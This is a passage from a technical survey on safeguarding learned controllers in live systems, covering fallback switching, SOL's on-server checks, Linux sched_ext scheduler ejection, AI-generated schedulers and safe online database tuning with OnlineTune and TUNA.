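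An operator can also set the threshold by the fraction of dangerous states it may miss. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) does this for a learned controller of an electricity network. The researchers collect states in which the controller does much worse than a reference policy, then place the threshold so that only a chosen fraction of them fall below it and go undetected. With 200 such states and a limit of 5%, at most about ten would be missed. The method limits misses only among the collected states, and it does not limit false alarms.

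False alarms can do harm beyond reducing performance. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* warns that they can train operators to ignore alerts. Even when a program handles every alarm, more intervention can lower average quality. *SafeLink-Agent* (2026) corrects risky bitrate choices over Starlink satellite connections. For a learned controller called SABR, an adaptive version of the guard intervened in 12.5% of cases and a fixed version in 11.3%. Compared with the fixed version, the adaptive one reduced the share of sessions with severe problems from 12.3% to 11.0% but lowered average viewing quality by about 1%. Many operators would accept that trade-off. For Pensieve, the guard improved both measures over having no guard, because avoiding long stalls outweighed the lower bitrates.

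### Returning control without flapping

If the same threshold governs switching to the fallback and switching back, control can flap, or pass rapidly between the two policies. In the earlier queue example, the alarm triggers at 410 requests, and the queue grows by 600 requests a second under the learned policy and shrinks by 300 a second under the fallback. With a single threshold, control would switch about four times a second.

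The usual remedy is a lower threshold for returning control to the learned policy. *How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) applies this to a policy that chooses only the hedging timeout. The fallback turns hedging off when any queue exceeds 50 jobs and returns control once every queue is below 3. The rule in the earlier experiment, which waits for all queues to drain, is stricter and could keep the fallback running for a long time on a busy system. At 80% load, a server is idle only a fifth of the time, and all ten are idle together much less often. Long periods under the fallback also slow learning, because the standard training method that Mao and colleagues used has to discard the data from those periods.

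Separate thresholds slow flapping but cannot stop it if the learned policy is still bad when it returns. In the queue example, with a return threshold of 100, the queue would climb to 500 and drain back to 100 every two seconds. An engineer can limit the number of returns, for instance by keeping the fallback in control after three alarms in a minute until someone has investigated. If the policy is still learning, alarms that recur after a long quiet period can also suggest that the workload has changed, so Mao and colleagues increase exploration when this happens.

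### Handing over internal state

Many policies rely on a memory of recent events, which a switch can leave empty or wrong. Suppose a learned congestion controller has cut its window from 261 packets to 11, as Sage did, and Cubic takes over on a path with a 100-millisecond round trip. After 4.3 seconds, the window has grown to about 230 packets if Cubic inherits 261 as M, the last window size known to fill the link, but to only about 42 if it uses 11.

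The larger value is worse if the link really has slowed to 5 megabits per second, because 42 packets already fill it and the other 188 would add nearly half a second of delay. The fallback should inherit network measurements where possible, but it should not assume that the failed policy drew correct conclusions from them.

When the learned policy regains control, it also needs to distinguish the results of its own choices from those of the fallback. Hamadanian and colleagues therefore include the fallback's status among the policy's inputs.

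Control can also pass gradually from the fallback to the learned policy. In a longer version of the work, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022), a new video policy at first chooses bitrates only when the amount of stored video is above a high threshold, and the buffer-based rule handles the rest. The threshold falls to zero as training proceeds. Since the policy would otherwise get no early experience of a nearly empty buffer, it is given a false buffer level, chosen at random between zero and the true one. It can then practise on risky cases while the real buffer protects the viewer from stalls. This avoided the early stalls of unguarded training, which had lasted as long as the video itself, and did not harm the final policy. The method works because a simple formula predicts how the buffer will change, which is rarely true of a database or a server cluster.

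### A policy for each workload

A fallback limits the harm after a change in workload, but the learned policy still has to adapt, and it may forget what it learned before. Hamadanian and colleagues add a detector that identifies the current workload from the arrival rate and size of jobs. Each workload has its own learned policy, which explores only once, when that workload first appears. A single queue monitor and fallback protect the system throughout.

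The test used ten simulated servers and traffic recorded at a large web service. Without the fallback, response times during exploration were up to ten times as long as the worst with it, and in some runs the policy never learned to control the queues. Once jobs waited longer than 300 milliseconds, the longest timeout available, the balancer duplicated every job. The policy could recover only by stopping the duplication, but it could not learn this in time because the growing queues kept producing states it had never encountered.

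Learning one workload took about 728,000 decisions at half-second intervals, or roughly four days of traffic. When workloads alternated about every four days, separate policies did much better than a single one. When they alternated about every six minutes, a single policy that received information about the workload did as well as separate policies, because its training included all the workloads. The detector could be wrong 10% of the time without harming performance.

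General-purpose change detectors did much worse on real traffic. The longer version tested one that declares a change when the system stops behaving as a learned model predicts. With its standard settings, this detector created hundreds of policies because real traffic is so noisy. Even after tuning, it could not tell busy periods from quiet ones in a fast-changing trace, but a simple detector based on features the engineers chose could.

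## Guarding schedulers and resource managers on live machines

Most of the experiments on switching used simulators, where the monitor always runs on schedule. On a live server, a learned policy and its guards are ordinary programs that compete with customers' work for processor time and can run late, hang or crash. A guard therefore has to work even when the program it guards has stopped responding.

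### Learning beside customers' work

A cloud server runs many small management programs alongside the virtual machines that customers rent. In *SOL*, Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) counted 77 such programs on Microsoft's Azure cloud and judged that 27 could benefit from learning on the server itself. They have to learn there because the useful patterns are brief. For example, one program predicts how many processor cores a customer will need over the next 25 milliseconds, and a prediction from a central service would arrive too late. But engineers cannot fully test a learned policy beforehand, because it develops only as it learns from a customer's workload. The management programs also have lower priority than that workload, so they may have to wait when the server is busy.

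SOL is a framework for writing programs that use a learned policy to manage a server's settings. It splits each program into two loops. The model loop collects measurements, updates the policy and puts predictions in a queue. The actuator loop takes predictions from the queue and changes the settings. The model loop is more likely to fall behind because learning needs far more computation than acting. Each prediction therefore has an expiry time, and if no fresh one arrives within a set period, the actuator loop takes a cautious action, such as returning the processor to its normal speed.

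A prediction that was right when the model made it may be wrong by the time the actuator uses it. To reduce this risk, Google's LAVA scheduler, which uses predictions of how long virtual machines will last, keeps updating those predictions while the machines run (Worah and Maas, 2025, *Solving virtual machine puzzles*).

SOL also requires developers to write several checks. Data validation discards impossible measurements before the model can learn from them. Model assessment regularly tests whether the predictions are still good enough. If they are not, SOL withholds them and can send the actuator the output of a simple rule instead. The model keeps learning in the meantime and may recover. A last check, in the actuator loop, monitors for signs of harm to customers or the server independently of the model. If it finds any, SOL calls a function that limits the damage and pauses the loop until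 the harm has stopped.

Every program also has a clean-up function that stops it and restores the server to a normal state. The function does not depend on anything the program has stored, and running it twice does no harm, so an on-call engineer can use it on a crashed or hung program without knowing how the model works. The clean-up can still be incomplete. One program moves little-used data to slower memory, and its clean-up function can bring back only what fits in fast memory.

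### Breaking the programs on purpose

Wang and colleagues built three programs with SOL:

| Program | What it decides | Sign of a bad model | Sign of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock | How fast to run a customer's cores, every second | Overclocking has earned too little reward compared with normal speed | The cores have done little useful work for 100 seconds |
| SmartHarvest | How many idle cores to lend to other work, every 25 milliseconds | Customers often run out of idle cores | Customers' work waits too long for a core |
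| SmartMemory | Which data to move to slower memory, every 38 seconds | A sample shows that the model misses over 25% of memory accesses | Over 20% of accesses go to the slower memory |

SmartOverclock uses reinforcement learning and picks a speed at random 10% of the time. Exploring on customers' machines is tolerable because a bad choice lasts only a second and either slows the machine slightly or wastes a little electricity. The original SmartHarvest, written before SOL, has 1,900 lines of code, and the version with all of SOL's safeguards has 1,990.

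The researchers then injected faults and ran the programs with and without the relevant safeguards. The SmartMemory test used a difficult workload instead of a fault.

| Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock: 5% of readings are invalid | Performance falls 17% | No loss |
| SmartOverclock: the model always picks the top speed | Power rises 268% | Power rises 18% |
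| SmartOverclock: the model loop stalls for 30 seconds | Power rises 36% | Power rises 3% |
| SmartHarvest: the model learns from periods when every core was busy | 99th-percentile response time rises by up to 40% | It rises by well under 10% |
| SmartMemory: the workload keeps starting and stopping | Target met 66% of the time | Target met 90% of the time |

The 268% rise occurred on a disk-bound workload, which gains nothing from a faster processor. The same broken model did well on a data store that benefits from a faster processor, because the top speed happened to be the right choice there. A check on results therefore cannot detect a broken model until the model makes wrong choices.

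In the test with the 30-second stall, the stall began just as a batch of work finished. A version of the program that waited for the next prediction kept an idle processor overclocked throughout the stall. SOL's actuator stopped waiting after five seconds and restored the normal speed.

SmartHarvest's fault is harder to notice. If the program leaves a customer three cores and the customer uses all three, the measurement is three whether the customer needed three cores or six. A model that learns from it may leave too few cores again, and the next measurement will seem to confirm the choice. SmartHarvest therefore discards data from periods when every core was busy, which a simple range check would have accepted.

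SmartMemory's target was to serve at least 80% of memory accesses from fast memory. With only the check for harm, the program recovered quickly from brief violations but took several minutes when the model stayed wrong for longer. Each correction moves 100 regions of 2 megabytes each back to fast memory, so the corrections may not keep up when the model has misplaced several gigabytes. The model check prevented the long violation by withholding the bad predictions. Even with both checks, the program missed its target 10% of the time on this workload, which the researchers had designed to be hard to learn.

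All of these tests ran on a single server, and Wang and colleagues injected the faults themselves. The results are good evidence that each safeguard works against the kind of fault it was built for, but weak evidence about unanticipated faults or how often the checks would raise false alarms on customers' machines. Single-server tests also cannot show what happens when a faulty update breaks the same program on thousands of servers. An 18% rise in power is minor on one machine but might overload a data centre's supply if it happened on every machine at once.

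### Guards inside the operating system

Each of SOL's checks belongs to one program. Saxena and colleagues object that the checks leave out goals that several learned policies affect together, such as treating all the tasks on a machine fairly. They also think SOL makes developers write too much code. Their own proposal is for the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the whole machine. Kernel developers are wary of learned policies.

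In the proposed framework, a developer states a property that must hold and an action to take if it doesn't. A tool then turns the statement into a monitor that runs in the kernel. The researchers list six kinds of property:

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | Recent inputs resemble the training data |
| Robust decisions | A small error in a measurement does not change the decision much |
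| Legal outputs | The policy allocates only memory that is available |
| Good decisions | A cache does better than one that discards items at random |
| Worthwhile cost | Running the model takes less time than its decisions save |
| Fairness and liveness | No ready task waits more than 100 milliseconds |

A model's running time matters more in a kernel than in a video player, because many kernel decisions take only microseconds. A model that takes 20 microseconds to run and saves 10 makes the system slower, even if every prediction is right.

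When the framework's monitor detects a violation, it can log it, replace the policy with a fallback, start retraining the model on newer data, or lower the priority of some tasks or kill them. Logging suits early warnings, such as a slow drift in the inputs. Retraining takes too long to help with the current problem, and a hostile program could waste resources by triggering it repeatedly. Killing tasks, which Linux already does when memory runs out, is a last resort for when no fallback would help.

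Developers write the rule separately from its trigger, which determines when the kernel checks the rule. The trigger is either a timer or a call to a particular function. An engineer can therefore run a slow check once a second and a fast one at every decision, and change the timing later without editing the rule. Hard invariants need a function-call trigger. If the kernel checked only once a second whether a policy had allocated more memory than exists, it would find the violation after the policy had already made the allocation.

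The worked example is LinnOS, a learned model that predicts whether a solid-state drive will answer a request quickly. If the model predicts a slow answer, the system sends the request to another drive that holds a copy of the data. If it wrongly predicts a fast one, the request goes to a slow drive and waits. The guard checks the rate of these mistakes every second and turns the model off if the rate exceeds 5%. Presumably this means 5% of the "fast" predictions, but the paper doesn't define the rate, so an engineer would have to. Suppose the model predicts "fast" for 9,000 requests and "slow" for 1,000, and 480 of the "fast" predictions are wrong. That is 5.3% of the "fast" predictions but 4.8% of all requests, so the guard would turn the model off only if the rate is measured against "fast" predictions.

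In the single run that Saxena and colleagues show, average delay falls after the guard turns the model off. The example has no rule for turning it back on. While the model is off, no request depends on its predictions, so the error rate can't show whether the model has improved. An engineer could let the model keep making predictions that the system ignores, as SOL does, and compare them with the actual delays.

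Saxena and colleagues warn that several guards together can make a system oscillate, because correcting one violation may cause another. For example, one guard might move data into fast memory whenever responses are slow, while another moves data out whenever fast memory is nearly full. Although each works alone, together they could move the same data back and forth. Separate thresholds for acting and stopping would slow this down, but if no arrangement satisfies both rules, the engineer has to decide which takes priority. Saxena and colleagues proposed the framework at a workshop in 2025, and a full evaluation does not seem to have followed.

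### When Linux ejects a scheduler

Linux already has a guard with a built-in fallback for processor scheduling. Since version 6.12, its sched_ext feature has let administrators replace the scheduler while the machine is running. The custom scheduler is an eBPF program, which the kernel will run only after a component called the verifier has examined its code. The verifier rejects code that might touch memory it shouldn't, loop without limit or fail to release a lock. A scheduler that never runs one of its tasks can still pass, because the verifier does not detect starvation or unfairness, as Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Agentic OS*.

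A monitor in the kernel covers part of this gap. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class* page, the kernel ejects a custom scheduler if it detects an internal error or if a task that is ready to run stalls. An operator can also force the ejection by pressing a key combination or stopping the program that loaded the scheduler. In each case, all tasks return to the kernel's default scheduler, which shares processor time fairly among them. If an error caused the ejection, the kernel also saves debugging information.

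This is the Simplex pattern, with the default scheduler as the trusted controller. Simplex requires that the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, and the verifier helps meet that condition. The kernel manages the handover in a bypass mode that gives each task 5-millisecond turns by default. It also corrects some bad decisions without ejecting the scheduler. For example, if the scheduler chooses a processor that a task is not allowed to use, the kernel picks another and increments a counter. An operator could watch such counters for early signs of trouble.

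The kernel's time limit for a stalled task is 30 seconds, which is both the default and the maximum (Heo, 2025). That is 300 times the 100 milliseconds in Saxena and colleagues' example. A scheduler that ran a task briefly every 29 seconds would never exceed the limit, but users would think the program had frozen.

A scheduler's developer can set a shorter limit on how long tasks can wait, but on an overloaded machine some tasks may wait for seconds under any scheduler. A one-second limit would then eject a scheduler that was working correctly, even though the default scheduler would do no better.

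Meta runs sched_ext on a large scale. Engineers upgrading its advertising servers found that Linux's newer default scheduler, EEVDF, slowed the service (Meta, 2026). They wrote a custom scheduler that divides the processors into two flexible pools, one for work that users' requests are waiting on and one for less urgent work. The 99th-percentile delay in retrieving ads fell by 28% compared with the old kernel and its scheduler, though some of that drop may be due to the new kernel. Later versions of the custom scheduler cut the service's delay by a further 60%.

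If the kernel ejects this scheduler, the servers go back to EEVDF, whose delays Meta was trying to avoid. The service would probably keep running, but more slowly. A fault in the custom scheduler could affect many machines at once, so an operator needs enough spare capacity to absorb the slowdown on all of them.

Lu, Andrei and Somaru (2025) presented another deployment at Meta, on machines that train AI models. Dai and Newton (2025), in *How do we make a Steamdeck scheduler work on large servers*, discussed a scheduler that could become the default across the company's servers. These schedulers are evidence that sched_ext works at scale, but they rely on rules that engineers chose, so they are not evidence that it contains the failures of learned policies. Meta's account of its advertising servers omits how often the kernel has ejected the scheduler.

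### Schedulers written by AI

An AI system can also write a scheduler as ordinary code. The server then doesn't have to run a model, so it avoids late predictions and the slowdown from inference. Engineers can read and test the code like any other.

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves algorithms, found a simple rule for Borg, the software that assigns work to machines in Google's data centres. The rule had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. According to Google DeepMind (2026), Google has since deployed AlphaEvolve's algorithms across critical parts of its infrastructure. Google Cloud customers can now give the system a starting algorithm and a goal, and it searches for a better algorithm (Beyer, 2026).

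The wording of the goal matters, because a scheduler can reach a narrow goal by harming everything outside it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *MorphSched*, had language models write complete sched_ext schedulers, each for one service sharing a machine with at most one background job. They warn that a model told only to speed up the service may produce a scheduler that starves the background job or the system's own tasks. MorphSched therefore gives each candidate two penalties:

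service penalty = max(0, L/L* − 1)

background penalty = max(0, ρ − T/T₀).

L is the service's 99th-percentile delay, and L* is the target, set as a fraction of the delay under Linux's default scheduler. T is the background job's throughput, T₀ is its throughput under the default scheduler, and ρ is the share of T₀ that the job must keep. MorphSched accepts a candidate only if both penalties are zero.

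In one test, the service was the Redis database and the background job was a program that keeps the processor busy. The generated scheduler cut Redis's delay from 14.1 to 10.9 milliseconds, and the background job kept 89% of its throughput. If ρ is 0.85, the background penalty is zero. If the job had kept only 60%, the penalty would have been 0.25, and MorphSched would have rejected the scheduler no matter how fast Redis became.

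The generated schedulers improved the service's main performance measure in all 120 combinations of machine, service and background work, by 26.5% on average. In the selection of cases where Zhang and colleagues counted attempts, 12 of 69 candidates failed to compile or to pass the verifier, and 33 of the remaining 57 missed the performance requirements. Code that passes the verifier may still schedule poorly, so engineers have to measure it under load.

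Even these measurements can miss starvation. If the background job has 20 workers and one of them never runs, the other 19 can use its processor time, and total throughput may not fall. The penalties also leave out the system's own tasks.

Reading the code can reveal other faults. The Redis scheduler identifies tasks by name, favouring redis-server and holding back stress-ng, the test program that kept the processor busy. On a production machine, the background work would have other names, so the scheduler would not hold it back. A user might also gain priority by naming a program redis-server. A reviewer could notice both problems quickly, since the generated schedulers are only hundreds of lines long.

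Other faults depend on where the code runs. Zheng and colleagues' system wrote a scheduler for batches of 39 short tasks and one long one. The scheduler runs the longest task first, which cut delay by 20% on average. This works for a fixed batch because the long task would otherwise still be running alone after the short ones finished. On a machine where long tasks keep arriving, the short ones might never run. The code is unsafe for that workload, even though it is readable and does what its author intended.

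Testing such code is risky. When Zheng and colleagues simply asked an AI agent to write a basic scheduler, it succeeded in one of three attempts. The agent needed full control of the machine and could have crashed it. Models have improved since 2025, but tests still need to be isolated. The system they built therefore withholds full control from the agent. The system runs the verifier, checks the code for signs of starvation and unfairness, and tries the scheduler in a small virtual machine. It then releases the scheduler on a limited basis and reverts it if performance falls. Their preliminary evaluation measures speed and cost but not how many bad schedulers these checks would catch.

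*Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (2025) describes a similar precaution for AI-written congestion control. The project attaches the generated code to the kernel as an eBPF program, because a bug in code compiled directly into the kernel could crash the whole machine.

Zhang and colleagues say that their schedulers would need stronger analysis, longer stress tests and deployment-specific guards before production use. The most useful guard would probably check whether the workload still matches the one the scheduler was written for, and return to the default scheduler if it does not. A second monitor should track how long each task waits, because total throughput can stay high while one task starves. Operators could also keep the default scheduler on a few machines for comparison, as Mao and colleagues suggest for load balancers. This is easy because Linux can switch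 schedulers without a restart.

They would also have to repeat the tests after every kernel upgrade, because the Linux kernel documentation gives no guarantee that the functions a custom scheduler relies on will stay the same between versions.

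## Tuning the settings of a live database without falling below the default

Linux can replace a faulty scheduler with its default without a restart. Bad database settings are harder to undo, because some settings take effect only after a restart and a bad value can stop the database from starting again. A tuner that learns by trying settings on a live database must therefore reject most bad ones before trying them. The usual minimum standard is that the database should never run slower than with its default settings.

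### Why knobs are hard to tune

Oracle's database has more than 400 knobs, and many of them depend on each other. For example, one knob sets the size of a memory pool for SQL statements, and another reserves part of that pool for large objects. The reserved part cannot exceed half the pool, so shrinking the pool can make the second knob's value invalid.

A bigger cache usually makes a database faster, but the database can fail if its total memory use exceeds what the machine has. Oracle won't start if its cache is larger than physical memory, according to Van Aken, Yang and colleagues (2021) in *An Inquiry into Machine Learning-based Automatic Configuration Tuning Services*. Some oversized caches pass the start-up checks because Oracle allocates memory gradually, and the database then crashes under load.

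Measurements are noisy too. In the bank data centre that Van Aken and colleagues studied, the time to process the same work with the same settings varied by up to a factor of four on a single virtual machine, probably because of delays in storage it shared with other machines. With that much noise, a single measurement showing a 10% improvement is weak evidence that the new settings are better.

A setting that outperforms the default may stop doing so as the workload changes. In *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2022) applied the best settings that two tuners had found to a workload whose mix of transactions slowly changed. After 75 minutes, the database ran slower than it would have with the default.

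### Tuning a copy or the live system

Most tuners avoid the danger by working on a copy of the database. They replay recorded traffic under many configurations and give the operator the best one to install. According to *TUNA* (Freischuetz, Kroth and Kanellis, 2025), support teams and customers generally prefer to start this way because they can schedule and monitor the change like any other.

To tune a copy of the database instead, the operator needs a second machine, permission to duplicate the data, and a way to replay traffic realistically. At the bank, each tuning session took three to five days and replayed the same ten minutes of traffic, so the resulting settings may suit those ten minutes better than the following week's traffic.

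A tuner that runs on the live database doesn't need a copy of it and works with current traffic, but every trial affects the database's users. The tuner can usually change only the settings that don't require a restart, which excludes some important ones.

### How OnlineTune decides what to try

OnlineTune, the tuner that Zhang and colleagues developed at Peking University and Alibaba, changes the settings of a live MySQL database every three minutes. At each step, it tries to solve this problem:

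maximise f(θ, c) by choosing θ, subject to f(θ, c) ≥ τ.

Here θ is the configuration (the values of all the knobs), and c is the context (the current workload and data), which the tuner cannot control. The function f gives the resulting performance, such as transactions per second, and τ is the safety threshold.

OnlineTune sets τ to the performance the default configuration would give in the same context. A fixed threshold would not work, because throughput falls under any configuration when fewer requests arrive. But a database cannot run two configurations at once, so the tuner has to estimate the default's performance from past measurements or run the default for a while. An estimate that is too low weakens the limit. If the default would handle 10,000 transactions a second and the estimate is 9,000, the tuner may accept configurations that are 10% slower than the default.

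The search starts from an initial safe set, which contains at least one configuration already known to be safe, normally the default itself. From the trials so far, a Gaussian process, as in the radio network study, predicts the performance of each untried configuration, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The uncertainty σ is small near configurations that OnlineTune has tried in similar contexts and grows with distance from them. A configuration passes only if

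μ − βσ > τ,

where a larger β makes the test more cautious.

OnlineTune describes the context using the rate of incoming queries, a numerical summary of their text, and the database's estimates of how many rows they will read. Its model measures how similar two trials are by adding the similarity of their configurations to the similarity of their contexts. Because of this sum, a change in workload raises or lowers the predictions for all configurations by the same amount, so the model cannot represent a setting that helps one workload and harms another. OnlineTune partly makes up for this by grouping similar contexts and fitting a separate model to each group.

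OnlineTune also restricts where it searches, because its model's predictions are more reliable near previous trials than across all 40 knobs. At first it considers only configurations within about 5% of each knob's range from the best one found so far. It doubles this distance after a run of improvements and halves it after a run of failures. Occasionally it searches along a single line through the best configuration instead, which can take it further from where it started.

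OnlineTune separately checks configurations against fixed expert rules from MysqlTuner, an existing script that recommends database settings. One such rule keeps the total size of all buffers below the machine's memory. Some rules are too strict, so if the model repeatedly favours a configuration that one rule forbids, OnlineTune eventually tries it anyway. If such trials keep proving safe, it permanently relaxes the rule. This is reasonable for a rule of thumb, but the memory limit is a hard invariant, so engineers should exempt it. For each of the other rules, they can set how much evidence OnlineTune needs before overriding it.

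Among the configurations that pass, OnlineTune usually picks the one with the highest μ + βσ, which favours those that might perform very well. Occasionally it picks an uncertain one at the edge of the safe set, because a good result there would let the set expand.

### What the admission rule guarantees

Suppose the default handles 10,000 transactions a second and β is 2.

| Candidate | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus two standard deviations | Result |
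|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11,500 | 1,000 | 9,500 | Rejected |
| B | 10,800 | 300 | 10,200 | Admitted |

The tuner tries B even though A is probably faster. If later trials near A reduce A's standard deviation to 700, A's lower limit rises to 10,100 and A also passes.

The rule limits how often the database performs worse than the default, but does not prevent this entirely. A 5% error rate per step allows about 50 breaches in 1,000 steps. At three minutes a step, those steps take 50 hours, so users could experience roughly one slow period an hour. The actual number would be lower if most of the chosen configurations performed well above the default.

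Allowing only one breach in 1,000 steps (an error rate of 0.1%) would require a margin of about 3.1 standard deviations if the model's errors follow a normal distribution. Candidate B's lower limit would then be 9,870, so the tuner would reject B too and might make little progress. An operator has to choose between faster tuning and fewer breaches. A few breaches are acceptable if each one lowers throughput by 2% for three minutes, but not if one hangs the server.

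The default is also a weak standard when it performs poorly. In one of Freischuetz and colleagues' experiments, tuning raised PostgreSQL's throughput from about 300 transactions a second to 5,756. A threshold set at the default would still allow a configuration that handles 310 transactions a second, which users would experience as an outage. Once a better configuration has performed reliably, the operator could raise the threshold to, say, 90% of its performance.

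### Unsafe choices in OnlineTune's tests

Zhang and colleagues tested OnlineTune on a MySQL server with eight virtual processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. They tuned 40 settings for 400 intervals, or 20 hours, while changing the mix of queries. The workloads were standard benchmarks for order processing, social media and complex analysis. They compared OnlineTune with tuners designed for use on copies of a database, including versions of OtterTune, CDBTune and QTune.

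Between 22% and 98% of the configurations chosen by the tuners compared with OnlineTune performed worse than the default set by database administrators. OnlineTune made 91% to 99.5% fewer unsafe choices and never caused a system failure, while the other tuners caused several. In a separate demonstration on a steady workload, two of the other tuners chose configurations worse than the default 50% to 70% of the time. They also hung the server twice by assigning more memory than the machine had.

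OnlineTune processed 16% to 22% more work than the administrators' default would have. Part of its advantage over the other tuners comes from the design of the test, because they would normally try bad settings on a copy of the database. The comparison is good evidence that an ordinary tuner should not run directly on a live database, but weaker evidence that OnlineTune is safe, because 20-hour runs on one small server would probably miss rare failures.

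OnlineTune's remaining unsafe choices were mostly mild. On six hours of traffic recorded from a real monitoring service, it made several at the start, but all stayed within 10% of the default's performance. It made others when the workload switched abruptly from order processing to analysis. OnlineTune measures the context at the start of each interval and keeps one configuration for the rest of it, so it can't respond to a change partway through until the next interval.

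OnlineTune's safety restrictions sometimes slowed its search. On a steady order-processing workload, its best configuration was 17% better than the default, compared with 20% for an ordinary Gaussian-process tuner. OnlineTune took 176 steps to get within 10% of the best known result, while the ordinary tuner took 74. On the other two benchmarks, OnlineTune found the better configuration, perhaps because staying near good configurations made the search more efficient.

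In tests of OnlineTune, removing the model's lower limit led to far more unsafe choices than removing the expert rules. But the rules caught a kind of error that the model is poorly suited to predict. The knob thread_concurrency limits how many threads may work inside MySQL's storage engine at once. A value of 1 permits a single thread, but 0 means no limit. The Gaussian process predicts similar results for neighbouring values, so after good results at 0, OnlineTune was likely to try 1, which left the server with too few working threads. A rule prevents this by rejecting limits below half the number of processors.

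### When performance is less smooth than the model assumes

The thread knob is an extreme case of a general problem. The mathematical guarantees for this kind of tuning require a known upper bound on how sharply performance can vary between configurations. The algorithm uses this bound to calculate β, so if the bound is too low, β is too small and the margin βσ is too narrow.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) measured the effect with SafeOpt, the algorithm that introduced this approach to safe search. The researchers ran it 10,000 times on an artificial function for which they knew the correct bound:

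| How SafeOpt set its safety margin | Runs with at least one unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Always two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Calculated from a bound a quarter of the true value | 1,338 |
| Calculated from the correct bound | 0 |

The guarantee allowed unsafe trials in 1% of runs, or 100 runs. The commonly used fixed margin of two standard deviations led to unsafe trials in almost 29 times as many. A tuner can't ensure safety just by assuming a very large bound, because the margins would then be too wide for any new configuration to pass.

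Nobody has a practical way to work out the correct bound in advance. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that algorithms that rely on it cannot currently be guaranteed safe in practice. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the bound from data, deliberately erring high, and proves a statistical guarantee. The 2024 paper had objected to estimating a similar quantity from trials because those trials would already need to be safe.

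Its own solution replaces the bound with two quantities that an engineer can understand. One is L, the most that performance can change per unit of distance between configurations, and the other is E, the largest possible measurement error. After measuring performance y at one configuration, the tuner may try another at distance d if

y − E − Ld ≥ τ.

Suppose a database's measured throughput is 10,800 transactions a second, the measurement is wrong by at most 300, and each gigabyte of cache changes throughput by at most 50. True throughput is then at least 10,500, so the tuner can change the cache by up to 10 gigabytes without falling below 10,000. If both bounds are correct, this holds every time, not just with high probability.

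For a database, though, both E and L are hard to know. When measurements vary fourfold, E becomes so large that almost no change would pass, and no reasonable L covers a step from unlimited threads to one. These papers tested their methods on artificial functions and control problems such as balancing a pendulum. On a live database, fixed rules still have to exclude the settings where performance drops abruptly, and a smooth model can then handle the rest.

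### When the best setting fails on another machine

A configuration tuned on a copy of the database may behave differently on the production machine. Freischuetz and colleagues ran 30 tuning sessions for PostgreSQL, each on its own cloud machine, and moved the winning configuration from each session to new machines of the same type. Thirteen of the configurations were unstable, and some lost more than 70% of their performance.

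The instability came from a query for which the database had two plans with almost the same predicted running time, although one actually took about a hundred times as long. The hardware was working normally, but under the unstable configurations, tiny differences between machines were enough to change which plan the database chose.

TUNA, the researchers' sampling method, tests each promising configuration on more machines, up to ten. It calculates the relative range,

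(highest result − lowest result) / average result,

and treats a configuration as unstable if this exceeds 30%. For example, if nine machines handle 2,000 transactions a second and the tenth handles 600, the average is still 1,860. The relative range is 75%, however, so TUNA marks the configuration as unstable and halves its score. For stable configurations, it adjusts the results for machine noise and then reports the lowest one to the tuner.

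On the order-processing benchmark, TUNA's configurations averaged 1,925 transactions a second, slightly fewer than the 1,989 from ordinary tuning on one machine. But TUNA's results varied only a third as much between machines, and two of the configurations from ordinary tuning did worse than the default. On an analytical workload from Microsoft's business, TUNA's configurations took 33 seconds on average, compared with 63 for ordinary tuning and 79 for the default.

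TUNA also avoided crashes in the Redis database. With three configurations from ordinary tuning, Redis ran out of memory and crashed 30% of the time. It crashed 8% of the time with the default, so matching the default is not always safe.

Noise also slows tuning. In simulations with random errors of 5%, a tuner needed 100 trials to reach the performance it otherwise reached in 40. On a live system, each extra trial could harm users.

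### Evidence from a bank and cloud services

In the most detailed field study, Van Aken and colleagues ran the OtterTune tuning service at the bank Société Générale in 2020. The 1.1-terabyte database belonged to an application that tracks IT problems across the company, and the bank's administrators had already tuned it. The researchers worked on five copies of the database, so the study shows what tuning can gain on a real workload but did not test whether tuning a live database is safe.

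The best configurations reduced the time the database spent on requests by up to 45%. The results depended heavily on how many settings the algorithms tuned and how those settings were chosen. When OtterTune picked 20 settings by itself, one reinforcement learning method did not beat the bank's default in any of three sessions. Variation in storage performance was probably part of the reason.

Because the trials ran on copies of the database, their failures did not affect the bank's staff. Some configurations kept the database from starting or crashed it. Others made it so slow that replaying the ten-minute recording took more than 45 minutes, at which point the researchers stopped the replay. This happened in 2% of trials with the Gaussian-process method, which settled quickly on good settings, and in 32% with random sampling.

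A failed replay can also look like an improvement to a naive tuner, because a replay that stops halfway uses less database time than a complete one. OtterTune corrects for this by dividing the database time by the share of transactions completed, so a replay that used 8,000 seconds before stopping halfway counts as 16,000. A crash counts as twice the worst result so far. The researchers also noticed that performance dropped at the same time every evening, and traced this to a routine maintenance task. A live tuner might have attributed the drop to whichever configuration it was trying.

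On a simple benchmark, Van Aken and colleagues got 75% to 95% of the performance of machine-tuned configurations by changing two settings as the MySQL and PostgreSQL manuals recommend. An operator should probably do this first, since it carries almost no risk and leaves less to gain from live experiments.

Cloud companies have developed several tuners, but most do little to ensure safety. *Automatic Configuration Tuning on Cloud Database* (Zhang and Babar, 2024) compares 18 tuning systems for databases and data analysis and lists a safety constraint for only two, OnlineTune and a system that avoids running out of memory. Some others are safer because they do less. Alibaba's iBTune adjusts only the size of the main memory cache, and its ResTune tries to cut resource use while still meeting targets for throughput and delay. Tencent's CDBTune trains beforehand and then keeps learning on the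 customer's database, and the comparison lists no safety constraint for it.

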